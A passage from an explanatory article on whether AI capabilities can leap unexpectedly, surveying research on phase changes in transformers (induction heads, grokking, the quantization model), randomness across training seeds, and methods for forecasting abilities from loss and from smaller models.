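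Hidden ability produces a leap only when somebody finds a method that brings out a large amount of it at once. If last year's model and this year's model each have 10 points that nobody has brought out, the measured gain between them is the same as if neither had any. In the earlier example, with the standard deviation back at 3, suppose there is a 10% chance that someone finds a method worth 12 extra points during the year. The chance of a gain above 19 points then rises from 0.1% to about 8.5%, and the chance of a stall hardly changes.

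Unlike widening the error bars, this breaks the symmetry. It is a better argument for a leap than ignorance alone because it relies on the fact that people have repeatedly found better ways to use models they already had. Its weak point is the 10%, because nobody has a good estimate of how much ability remains hidden in current models. Developers have spent years improving their tools and prompts, and may already have found most of the easy gains.

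### Equal chances and unequal stakes

Even if a leap and a stall are equally likely, at 6.7% each, a leap might deserve more attention. A stall would hurt investors and delay some useful medicines. If nobody had prepared for a leap, systems that are extremely good at breaking into computers could come into wide use before anyone had secured hospitals and power stations. Pachocki notes that an AI can be very dangerous without beating people at everything, as long as it beats them at enough things.

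Suppose a leap that nobody prepared for would do 100 units of harm, and a precaution that prevents the harm costs 1 unit. Under the confident forecast, the precaution prevents about 0.1 units of harm on average, which is less than it costs. Under the uncertain forecast, it prevents 6.7 units, which is much more than it costs. Admitting ignorance can therefore change what people should do, even though it raises the chance of a stall by exactly as much as the chance of a leap.

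This argument supports taking precautions but gives no reason to think a leap is more likely. Homeowners buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. The precaution also has risks. Pachocki wants slower scaling until companies can show their systems are safe, but he also says the strongest argument for training smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other people's AI. If a pause left hospitals exposed to attackers who hadn't paused, it might cause some of the harm it was meant to prevent.

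A surprisingly capable model and a disappointing one can also miss a forecast by different amounts, depending on what people measure. Suppose a forecaster's middle estimate is that next year's best model will complete tasks that take a skilled person 100 hours, and one standard deviation is a factor of two either way. Three standard deviations up is 800 hours, and three down is 12.5. If a less certain forecaster makes one standard deviation a factor of four, the middle estimate is still 100 hours and the two extremes are still equally likely, now at 6.7% each. But the average over all possibilities rises from about 127 hours to about 261, because a model can exceed the middle estimate by many hundreds of hours but fall short of it by at most 100.

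## Sudden changes inside networks and why they average out

Forecasters could better judge how wide to make their error bars if they knew whether abilities grow gradually inside a network or arrive all at once. Strict scoring can make gradual improvement look sudden, but a network can also go through a phase change, an abrupt change in what it computes. Researchers have found phase changes in real transformers, mostly small ones. It is much less clear that a phase change could be large enough to matter in a leading model.

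### Induction heads

The best-studied phase change lets a model continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. Suppose a story has mentioned "the Dursleys" and now reaches "the Durs". A reader who had never heard the name before would still expect "leys". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, traced this ability to pairs of attention heads, which are the units in a layer that pick out earlier tokens and copy information from them. If the model splits "Dursleys" into "D", "urs" and "leys", the pair works like this:

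1. A head in one layer labels every token with the token before it, so the first "leys" gets the label "after urs".
2. When the model reaches the second "urs", a head in a later layer, the induction head, searches for a token with the label "after urs" and finds "leys".
3. The induction head raises the probability that "leys" comes next.

This works for any tokens, including random sequences that never appeared in training, because the model has learned a small general method rather than a list of names.

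Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic followed 34 transformers through training. In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which is perhaps 1% or 2% of the way through training for a large model. To measure the heads' effect, they compared the loss at the 500th token of a passage with the loss at the 50th, since a model that uses context well should predict later tokens better. The gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 as the heads formed, then stayed there for the rest of training. A gap of 0.4 means the typical probability given to the right token is about one and a half times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th.

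The change also left a small bump in the overall loss curve, which briefly fell more steeply than before or after. Most new abilities, including arithmetic, are too small a part of the average to do this, so a visible bump means that predictions changed across a lot of text. Some predictions got worse, including "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" of the first Harry Potter book's opening, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

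The evidence that induction heads caused the improvement is strong for small models. A one-layer model can't connect two heads in this way, and one-layer models never improved much. When the team altered the attention calculation so that a single layer was enough, one-layer models improved too, and deeper ones improved earlier. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models destroyed almost all of their ability to learn from context. For large models the team had only correlations, drawn from as few as 15 snapshots of a training run. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) point out in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* that later research credits a different group of heads with few-shot learning.

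Induction heads show that phase changes are real, but they are poor evidence for a leap that comes with scale. They form at about the same point in training whatever the model's size, so a developer would come across them in a cheap two-layer model. Aoyama and colleagues even found a formula for when they form:

tokens = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

B is the number of passages the model sees before each adjustment of its parameters, and C is the length of each passage in tokens. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million tokens, and with 512 such passages, about 410 million. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.986 with the results in models of between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. A developer knows B and C before training starts, so can forecast this phase change. But researchers could fit the formula only because somebody had already discovered induction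 heads and worked out how to measure them.

### Grokking

A score can also jump long after the network has started to build the method behind it. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of a division table in arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do on a clock. Every number was written as an unrelated symbol. The network got almost all of that half right within 1,000 training steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of learning until about 100,000 steps and became nearly perfect only after close to a million. The team named this delayed jump "grokking".

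In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what was happening during the delay. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition table modulo 113, then analyzed how the trained network computed its answers. It had learned to add by turning numbers into angles. For some whole number k, it places the number a at k × a/113 of a full turn around a circle. Adding the angles for a and b gives the position of their sum modulo 113, because 113 corresponds to k full turns. To score a possible answer c, the network computes the cosine of the angle for a + b − c, which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right.

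A single circle barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 lands 112/113 of a turn away, so its cosine is 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network therefore used five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up the scores. On the k = 35 circle, the same wrong answer lands almost opposite the right one and scores −0.99.

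Knowing the method, the team could go back to earlier snapshots and ask how much of it was already there. They measured the loss when the network could use only the five circles, and the loss on its training examples when it could use everything except the circles. These two numbers divided the training into three periods:

| Passes through the training data | What changed inside the network | Performance on new sums |
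|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,400 | It memorised the training examples | Poor |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | It gradually built the circle method | Still poor |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | It discarded the memorised answers | Suddenly rose to almost perfect |

The network discarded its memorised answers because training constantly shrank its parameters, and the circle method works with smaller parameters than memorisation needs. Without this shrinking or something similar, these networks never grokked.

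For about 8,000 passes, the network made steady progress that didn't show in its answers to new sums. This is good evidence for the view that smooth changes underlie sudden ones. It doesn't yet help forecasters much, because Nanda and colleagues could define their measures only after studying the finished network, and they couldn't predict when the jump would come. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, nearly all demonstrations of internal early warnings still work backwards from a known result.

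Grokking may be rare in large language models. Power and colleagues found it much more pronounced on small tables than on natural data, and Nanda and colleagues found that with enough training examples the long delay disappeared, although the loss still dropped sharply. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports that delayed improvements came at different times for different groups of data, with no single moment when the whole model went from memorising to generalising. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) offers a closer parallel, because its models passed through their data only once, as language models mostly do. Useful features built up quietly inside them before they suddenly mastered a task, with no memorising stage first.

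### A smooth curve made of jumps

If a model learns thousands of things abruptly, its loss can still fall smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, showed how, starting from three assumptions:

1. What a model learns comes in separate skills and facts, and the model either has each one or doesn't.
2. A model learns the most frequently used skills first.
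3. The share of tokens that need the k-th skill is proportional to k^−(a+1), where a is a positive constant.

Suppose that every token needs exactly one skill, and that the loss on a token is u before the model learns that skill and v afterwards. Once the model has learned n skills, its average loss is v plus (u − v) times the share of tokens that need a skill it hasn't learned. That share is the sum of c × k^−(a+1) over every k greater than n, where c is the constant that makes all the shares add up to 1. For large n, an integral gives nearly the same answer as the sum:

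c × ∫ k^−(a+1) dk, from n to infinity = (c/a) × n^−a

So the loss is

L ≈ v + (u − v) × (c/a) × n^−a

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and the loss has the same form as the parameter term in the Chinchilla formula.

The curve looks smooth because each jump is tiny. When a model has learned n skills, learning one more lowers the remaining loss, L − v, by a fraction of about a/n. In Pythia, a family of open models, Michaud and colleagues measured a at about 0.083. For a model with 10,000 skills, the next one would lower the remaining loss by less than one part in 100,000.

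With an exponent that small, lowering the remaining loss by 5% takes 1.86 times as many skills, so a model that had 10,000 would gain about 8,600. Most of the new skills would be rare, meaning that few tokens require them, but a skill can be rare in text and still be very useful. If the quantization model is right, language models learn most of their skills in the small improvements at the end of a loss curve.

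To check that the mechanism could work, the team made up 500 puzzles, some of which came up much more often than others. Each asked a small network whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd number of ones. On any single puzzle, the network made no progress for a while and then quickly learned the solution, but the average over all 500 followed a smooth power law. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025), a mathematical analysis of simpler networks, also finds that abrupt learning on individual tasks produces a smooth overall curve when there are a great many tasks.

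It is uncertain whether real language models work like this. The team measured Pythia models' losses on each of about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, but on most it dropped at several, which the team interprets as a sign that most tokens need several skills. They acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation, and say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They also tried to find skills directly by grouping tokens whose predictions depended on the same parameters. One group involved continuing a numbered sequence. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about 1.24, compared with the theory's prediction of 1.08, but this is weak support because the uncertainty is at least 0.2.

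A sudden improvement in a network's overall performance doesn't prove that any part of it changed suddenly, just as a smooth loss curve doesn't rule out phase changes inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes controlled experiments in which many attention heads gradually became more like induction heads, and their contributions added up to a sudden improvement.

### The same training with different luck

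Michaud and colleagues also noted that some of the sharp drops on single tokens might be noise, because they had only one model of each size. A number called the seed determines a model's random starting parameters and the order of its training data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers hundreds of times with different seeds to find out how much chance affected the results.

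In one experiment, models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add numbers of 40 digits. The team trained 200 models of each size. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that mostly couldn't. As the models got larger, the share that succeeded generally rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

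Suppose (these numbers are made up) that the chance of learning an ability is 20%, 35%, 50%, 65% and 80% at five increasing model sizes. A company that trains one model at each size has about a one in seven chance of seeing three failures followed by two successes. It would probably conclude that the ability needs a model of the fourth size, even though a fifth of models at the smallest size would learn it and a fifth at the largest size would fail.

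The experiments did find real thresholds. No model below a certain size could add the longer numbers, and successful runs appeared suddenly once the models had three layers, or two attention heads in each layer. But the smallest size at which any run succeeded was well below the size at which most did, so the usual chart, which plots one model at each size, would have shown the threshold as too high.

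Zhao and colleagues found the same split in two tests of language. For one, they reset the last attention layer and the output layer of the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to random numbers, then trained it 80 times on a mixture of news and questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam:

| Share of exam questions in the training data | Scores of the 80 models |
|---|---|
| 5% | Nearly all close to 0% |
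| 10% | One group close to 0%, another at 25% or above |
| More than 20% | All around 25% or above |

Guessing earns 25%, so the two groups at 10% differed mainly in whether a model had learned to answer in the right format. The 1.5-billion-parameter version learned the format reliably from the 10% mixture.

In the other test, small models had to turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question. The right answer is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", but a model that moves the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" With one mixture of training sentences, three-layer models mostly scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%, because each had learned a rule, and for some it was the wrong one.

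These results are evidence against the idea that strict marking explains every jump. When the team measured loss on the exam questions instead of accuracy, the models still fell into separate groups, although their loss on ordinary training text formed a smooth distribution with a single peak. The results are also evidence against reading a jump on a chart as the model size at which an ability becomes possible.

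*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar randomness in when abilities appear during ordinary pretraining. The study examined Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each. Some of the smaller models never learned to repeat an earlier sequence. All of the models with 160 million or 410 million parameters did, though at different times, and larger models learned sooner on average. The probability of the right answer typically rose sharply from one training snapshot to the next.

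The team then took a snapshot of the network from just before the jump and replaced the attention patterns of up to 16 heads with their patterns from just after it. This made the ability appear early. Those heads had not been attending to the right positions, but most of the rest of the network was ready. The tasks were very simple, such as completing a pattern or working out which person in a sentence received something, so this doesn't show that a difficult ability would appear in the same way.

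Luck probably matters less for an ability well within a model's reach, since larger models in both studies learned more reliably. It matters most near the edge of what a model can learn, which is also where an unforeseen leap would happen. Companies can't afford to train their largest model ten times, so even a forecaster who understood an ability perfectly might give only the odds that the next model would learn it.

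### Tasks that need several skills

The quantization model turns jumps into a smooth curve by averaging over many tokens that each need one skill. A task that needs several skills at once does the opposite. Suppose a job is to read a company's accounts in Japanese and write an English memo about which branch is losing money. It might take five skills: reading Japanese, finding the right table, subtracting costs from sales, recognising one-off expenses, and writing the memo. Suppose also that these are the 100th, 400th, 900th, 2,000th and 5,000th skills that models learn. Both the job and the numbers are invented, but the losses follow from the quantization model with a = 0.083:

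| Skills learned in total | Skills the job needs that the model has | Remaining loss (100 skills = 100) | Jobs done correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 of 5 | 100 | 0% |
| 400 | 2 of 5 | 89 | 0% |
| 900 | 3 of 5 | 83 | 0% |
| 2,000 | 4 of 5 | 78 | 0% |
| 4,999 | 4 of 5 | 72 | 0% |
| 5,000 | 5 of 5 | 72 | 100% |

Learning the last skill lowers the remaining loss by less than 0.002%, but it takes the model from being unable to do the job to doing it reliably. Better marking wouldn't remove this jump, because a memo is useless if the model that wrote it can't read the accounts. A tester who checked the five skills separately could see that only one was missing, but couldn't tell how soon the model would learn it.

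Real models do tend to learn the parts of a task before the whole. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked 91 simple tasks through the training of models with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. Some tasks combined others, such as turning "run" into "running" and then writing it in capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, models learned the combined task no earlier than its parts. Different models also learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. They learned copying first and multi-step arithmetic near the end.

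But the simple tasks alone were not enough to predict when a model would learn a combined task. Liu and colleagues could predict a combined task's learning curve fairly well from tasks that looked similar inside the network. When they used only the simple tasks, the typical error grew by about 13 percentage points. Models apparently also have to learn something about combining skills.

Learning to combine skills can take little data. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), models that had already learned the component skills needed few examples of the combined task, less than a tenth of the available data, to learn the combined reasoning. A model that has every part of an important ability could therefore gain the ability quickly during later training, with no change in scale.

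### What a leap at the frontier would require

One job going from 0% to 100% is not a leap in capability. Suppose there are 1,000 important jobs, and the best models lack exactly one skill for each. If the missing skill is different for each job, models will learn to do the jobs one by one, and a capability index will rise smoothly. If the same skill is missing for all 1,000, the jobs will become possible together.

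Scaling could therefore cause an unforeseen leap through a phase change only if leading models lacked a skill that many important tasks share but had nearly everything else those tasks need. The second condition is hard to meet. If each task needed 20 other skills, and a model had each of them with an independent probability of 95%, learning the shared skill would let it do only about 36% of the tasks. The model would also have to learn the shared skill over a small range of scale or in a short time.

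The quantization model gives a reason to doubt that the best models still lack a skill that many tasks share. Such a skill will usually help predict a lot of text, so models should learn it early. Induction heads, for example, help with almost any passage that repeats itself, and they form very early in training. The skills that the best models still lack should mostly be specialised ones.

There are two possible exceptions to this. First, a skill might be rare in text but common in valuable work. People publish finished proofs and reports much more often than their abandoned attempts, so text might contain few examples of someone noticing, three days into a project, that the whole plan was wrong. A model that lacked this skill would fail at many long jobs but predict text almost as well as a model that had it.

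The other is that a skill might be hard to learn even though it is useful everywhere. Baherwani and colleagues trained transformers on artificial puzzles in which each answer depended on a few scattered pieces of the input. As the input got longer, some puzzles became impossible to learn. The models learned one version only through long plateaus and sudden drops in loss, but when training also pushed them to look in the right places, they learned it smoothly and almost immediately. A change in architecture or training that removed such an obstacle could bring a skill within reach at once. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds the possibility that models learn skills in sequence, starting each one only after learning the one before it. One obstacle could then hold back many later skills.

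Chain-of-thought reasoning is probably the closest known case, since it helps with many kinds of problem but gave the smaller LaMDA models no advantage. That pattern is consistent with the smaller models lacking a skill that many tasks share, but it doesn't show that one internal change was responsible. The phase changes researchers have examined closely occur in much smaller models, and either come early in training or affect narrow tasks.

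A developer watching the loss curve would probably notice another change as widespread as induction heads, because it would cause a bump in the curve. A skill that is important for work but rare in text would barely affect the loss, so the developer would have to test for it.

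## Forecasting abilities from loss and from smaller models

Tests measure what a model can do after it has been trained. To foresee a leap, a developer would have to predict the test results before training, either from the loss it expects the new model to reach or from smaller models it already has. In 2023 OpenAI showed that this is possible for at least one ability.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

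OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts. One was of GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own computer code, which was kept out of the training data. OpenAI fitted the curve L = aC^b + c to smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Here L is the loss, C is the training computation, and c is the loss that no amount of computation would remove. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at any results from the run, and the final loss was very close to the curve.

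The other forecast was of an ability. HumanEval is a set of programming problems in which a model writes a short Python function and a computer runs it to see whether it works. OpenAI predicted how often GPT-4 would pass from models that had used at most a thousandth of its computation, with the formula

−(average of ln(pass rate)) = α × C^(−k)

where α and k are positive constants. As an invented example, take a single problem and let k be about 0.3, so that the left side halves whenever computation grows tenfold:

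| Computation, as a share of the full model's | −ln(pass rate) | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1/1,000 | 4.6 | 1% |
| 1/100 | 2.3 | 10% |
| 1/10 | 1.15 | 32% |
| 1 | 0.58 | 56% |

A tester who let the two smallest models try the problem ten times each would probably see no successes and be shocked by the full model's 56%. If the tester instead drew 100,000 answers from each, they could measure both pass rates, notice that −ln(pass rate) had halved, and predict the 56%.

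*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) derives a very similar formula from the scaling laws for loss. If the loss on each token of the right answer shrinks towards zero as the same power of model size, the pass rate must follow a curve like the one in the table. The paper makes its forecast with the same argument that explained earlier jumps as a result of strict marking.

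OpenAI registered its HumanEval predictions before GPT-4 finished training, which makes them much better evidence than a curve drawn afterwards. The method requires every model to solve every problem at least once in a large number of attempts, because very low pass rates can't be measured. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The published chart shows the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. The excluded problems matter most here, because a leap would consist of solving problems that smaller models never solve.

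OpenAI also gave Hindsight Neglect as an example of a task on which performance was hard to predict. The model reads about a person who took a bet, with the odds and the outcome, and has to say whether taking the bet was the right decision. A bad bet is a bad decision even if the person wins. Smaller models had got worse at this task as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

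### Tasks that stay at chance until the loss is low enough

On some tasks, small models show no improvement that a forecaster could extrapolate. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models from scratch, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters. All of them used the same mixture of English and Chinese text, the same tokens and nearly the same design. The team plotted scores on 12 tests against loss. Models that had reached the same loss scored about the same, whether they were small and trained for a long time or large and trained briefly.

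Scores on eight of the tests rose from the start as loss fell. The other four tests were MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models of every size did no better than guessing on these four until their loss fell to about 2.2, when their scores began to rise.

The threshold remained when Du and colleagues re-marked the two exams using measures that give partial credit: the probability given to the right option, and the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared errors on all four options, so lower is better, and a model that knows nothing can score 0.75 by giving each option 25%. Brier scores improved before the loss fell to 2.2, but they were no better than 0.75. The models could have achieved that improvement just by learning not to favour one option, which requires no knowledge of the subject.

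Developers can predict loss, so a known threshold would be very useful to them, but the team found this one only by training models past it. They also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens, and all 28 stayed close to chance on these four tests. A forecaster with only those models could have seen that the tests were still too hard but not when that would change, so the method gives no warning for a task still at chance.

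Losses on different text or different tokens aren't comparable, so nobody can use the loss levels Pachocki published for OpenAI's models to tell which models had passed 2.2.

Two models with the same loss on the same text can have different abilities. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Elhady and colleagues (2025), who trained Llama 2 7B further on Basque, Arabic or Indonesian. For each language, one version saw only the new language and another also saw some English. The two versions ended with almost the same loss on the new language, but their scores on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven percentage points. Within the first 2,000 training steps, the version without English had lost nearly all of its ability to learn from examples in the prompt, and this change was not visible in the loss curve.

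A theory might eventually let forecasters calculate thresholds in advance. Gu and colleagues (2025; also described by Berti and colleagues) trained models on web text mixed with made-up biographies. Below a certain model size, or a certain share of biographies, the models memorised almost nothing about the people, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Gu and colleagues explain this by treating a model as having limited capacity, which training allocates to whatever reduces the loss most. From this they derive the minimum frequency at which a fact must appear for a model to learn it, which falls as M^(−(a+1)), where M is model size and a is the exponent in the scaling law for the web text. With the original Chinchilla exponent of 0.34, a model ten times larger would start to learn facts about 22 times rarer. Forecasters need rules like this, but this one works for facts that can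 be counted in the training text, and nobody knows how to count how often text calls for good planning.

### Predicting one test from others

Scores on ordinary tests are easier to compare between companies than losses are. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the results of 77 public models from 21 families on eight standard tests. They used principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities behind many measurements. Three such quantities captured about 97% of the variation in the eight scores, and the first alone nearly 80%. The first is roughly general ability, while the second and third emphasise reasoning and programming. Within a family of models, general ability rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training computation.

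To predict performance on a harder task, the team fitted an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃ + c))

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's three numbers. The constants b₁, b₂, b₃ and c describe the task, and the team estimated them from weak models' results on it.

Ruan and colleagues normally based their predictions on 47 models trained with no more computation than Llama 2 7B, and checked them on 30 stronger models. The tasks included four that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words, and answering questions in Persian. With so many models plotted, the apparent jumps became steep but smooth curves. Results from models that scored only slightly better than chance were often enough to predict where stronger models would start to improve rapidly. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May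 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models. The predictions held up, even for Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with roughly 400 times as much computation as Llama 2 7B.

The formula can forecast over this seemingly long range only once the new model has been trained, because it predicts how a model will do on one test from its scores on the standard ones. To forecast an untrained model, a developer would first have to predict its three numbers from the planned computation. When the team predicted the four tasks directly from computation, the errors were much larger. That comparison is a little unfair because some model families get more out of the same computation than others, and a developer working within one family would probably predict more accurately.

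A much larger survey of public models also found smooth curves that were hard to extrapolate. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed two snapshots of a public leaderboard, of 1,186 and 4,569 models. None of the 12 tests showed a sharp transition, but gains became unpredictable beyond about 7 billion parameters on the easier tests and about 84 billion on the harder ones. On three of the harder tests, scores fell.

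### Making an ability appear early

Suppose that every existing model is at chance on a task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get some information out of them anyway. Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on examples of the task, can bring out an ability that the model doesn't show when prompted. The more examples it gets, the weaker the model can be. The method works like this:

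1. Take snapshots of a small model at different points in its pretraining, so that each has a different loss.
2. Fine-tune copies of each snapshot on different numbers of examples, D.
3. For each D, find the loss E at which scores begin to rise above chance.
4. Fit a curve to these points, of the form E = k × (log D)^a + C.
5. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt. This gives the loss at which a model should show the ability without fine-tuning.

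The team fitted the curves using a model with 3 billion parameters from the open OpenLLaMA family, then checked them against the versions with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tasks the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true one. They then removed the later snapshots to see how early the forecast would still have worked:

| Test | What the model has to do | How much more computation the first successful models needed |
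|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer exam questions in 57 subjects | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | Solve school mathematics problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Judge whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Answer questions about everyday life | 1.9 times |

Snell and colleagues point out that this range is much smaller than the thousandfold range of the GPT-4 forecast, which dealt with problems that small models could already solve occasionally. It is also smaller than the increases in computation that developers have made. PaLM used about eight times as much computation as GPT-3, so a forecast with this range, based on GPT-3, would not have covered PaLM.

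The margin of 0.1 also matters more for large models. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, using a hundred times Chinchilla's computation would lower the loss by only 0.09. Losses on different text aren't strictly comparable, but an error that is harmless for a model with 3 billion parameters could put the forecast for a leading model off by a factor of a hundred in computation.

The team also tried the method on APPS, a collection of difficult programming problems. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of them. The team forecast that a Llama 2 model would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger Llama 2 model to test this with.

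Fine-tuning also needs worked examples. These exist for school mathematics, but they would be hard to collect for a job that takes an expert several months. For a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a power company's network, the forecaster would have to train a model to do the thing they were worried about.

### Why the score on a single test is hard to predict

Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict from scale, even though the answers are short and a computer can mark them. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the difficulty to the probability that models give to the wrong answers. Scaling laws describe how much probability a model gives to the text that actually comes next, but a multiple-choice score also depends on how much it gives to the other options.

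Predicting exactly how much probability a model will give the right option on a multiple-choice question may not be enough to predict whether it will be marked correct, because that also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong options. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.4 is marked correct if three wrong options get 0.2 each, but incorrect if a single wrong option gets 0.6.

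Researchers tracked how results on individual questions changed with training computation in five families of models. On ARC Challenge, a test of school science, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90% of the questions. When they divided the probability of the right answer by the total probability of all the options, the correlation was that strong for only about 40%. Scoring each answer as simply right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

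Switching to Brier scores didn't restore predictability. Schaeffer had also led the 2023 study in which that switch made sudden jumps disappear. The new result shows that the switch can smooth a chart without making the next point on it predictable.

Using more questions doesn't solve the problem either. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the effect on the score depends on whether either was close to overtaking the right one, so the changes don't simply cancel out across questions. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend for each wrong option on each question. They see some hope for this because right and wrong options tend to gain probability together as models grow, but for any given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by many orders of magnitude.

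Sorting questions by difficulty may help forecasters predict a sudden rise in the overall score. Wu and Lo (2024), whose work Berti and colleagues summarise, found that as models grew, scores on hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on easy questions rose, dipped and rose again. The two patterns could cancel out, so the overall score stayed flat until both were rising, then rose sharply. Fitting separate curves to easy and hard questions predicted the sharp rise better than fitting one S-shaped curve to all the questions. But forecasters need earlier models' results to know which questions are hard.

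In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) tested how often simple forecasts work by re-examining 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. On only 18 of them (39%) did scores lie close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, were very noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

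Most of the patterns in that 61% are not sudden improvements, and some would probably look more regular with better data. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group of models showed no trend only because their losses were too similar, while a group with a wider range of losses showed a clear one. The count is still good evidence against assuming that a task will follow a straight line just because another one did.

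Small experimental choices could also reverse a result. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama, on a test of conversational question answering. At a given loss, the models trained on RedPajama did better when loss was measured on C4 text, but the models trained on C4 did better when it was measured on computer code. A forecaster who predicts that some ability will appear at a loss of 1.9 therefore has to specify the text on which loss is measured.

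Averages over many tests are more predictable than single tests. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the earlier study that supplied the 46 tasks found clearer trends when it combined dozens of them. A developer may therefore be able to forecast its next model's capability index fairly well. But one ability could jump while the index, like the loss, stayed close to its forecast.

### Later training and agents

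Most of these methods forecast what a model can do after pretraining, with ordinary prompts. That was often good enough for GPT-4. OpenAI reported that on the multiple-choice exam questions it tried, GPT-4 did equally well on average before and after reinforcement learning, which at that stage rewarded answers that people preferred. Training on problems with checkable answers has since made models far better at reasoning without changing their pretraining loss, so a forecast based on that loss alone can't include the gain.

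Some evidence suggests that performance on agentic tasks is predictable. Ruan and colleagues looked at two collections of tasks in which a model acts over many steps, and set aside the results of the best models, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one collection and GPT-4 on the other. They predicted those scores accurately from weaker models, and programming ability was especially important. But they predicted only three scores, from two models working with simple tools. Developers had fine-tuned these models to follow instructions, but today's agents also rely on other kinds of later training and on much more computation when answering, both of which the team left to future work.

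Snell and colleagues suspect that their method may work less well for agents, because an agent must combine many skills and fine-tuning on a limited number of examples may not teach it to do so.

OpenAI's way of measuring very low pass rates might be more useful for reinforcement learning, which needs occasional successes to reward. A developer could use it to find out whether a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts or never. This would show whether training had any successes to reward, but not how far it would raise the pass rate.

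### Abilities that nobody has thought to test

All of these methods need a test for the ability being forecast. OpenAI used programming problems that a computer could mark, and Du and colleagues used exams. Ruan and colleagues needed weaker models' results on the task they wanted to predict, and Snell and colleagues needed examples to train on. A forecaster has none of these for an ability that nobody has thought of.

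Using only models trained with no more computation than Llama 2 7B, Ruan and colleagues could predict how much stronger models would gain on school mathematics from chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its steps. The gain was therefore foreseeable from weak models, but only for someone who already knew to ask for the steps, and nobody knew this when OpenAI released GPT-3.

If three numbers explain 97% of the differences between models on eight tests, abilities mostly improve together. An untested ability will then probably improve with the rest, so it is reasonable to expect few surprises. However, researchers chose the eight tests, and these resemble each other more than they resemble running a laboratory or deceiving an auditor.

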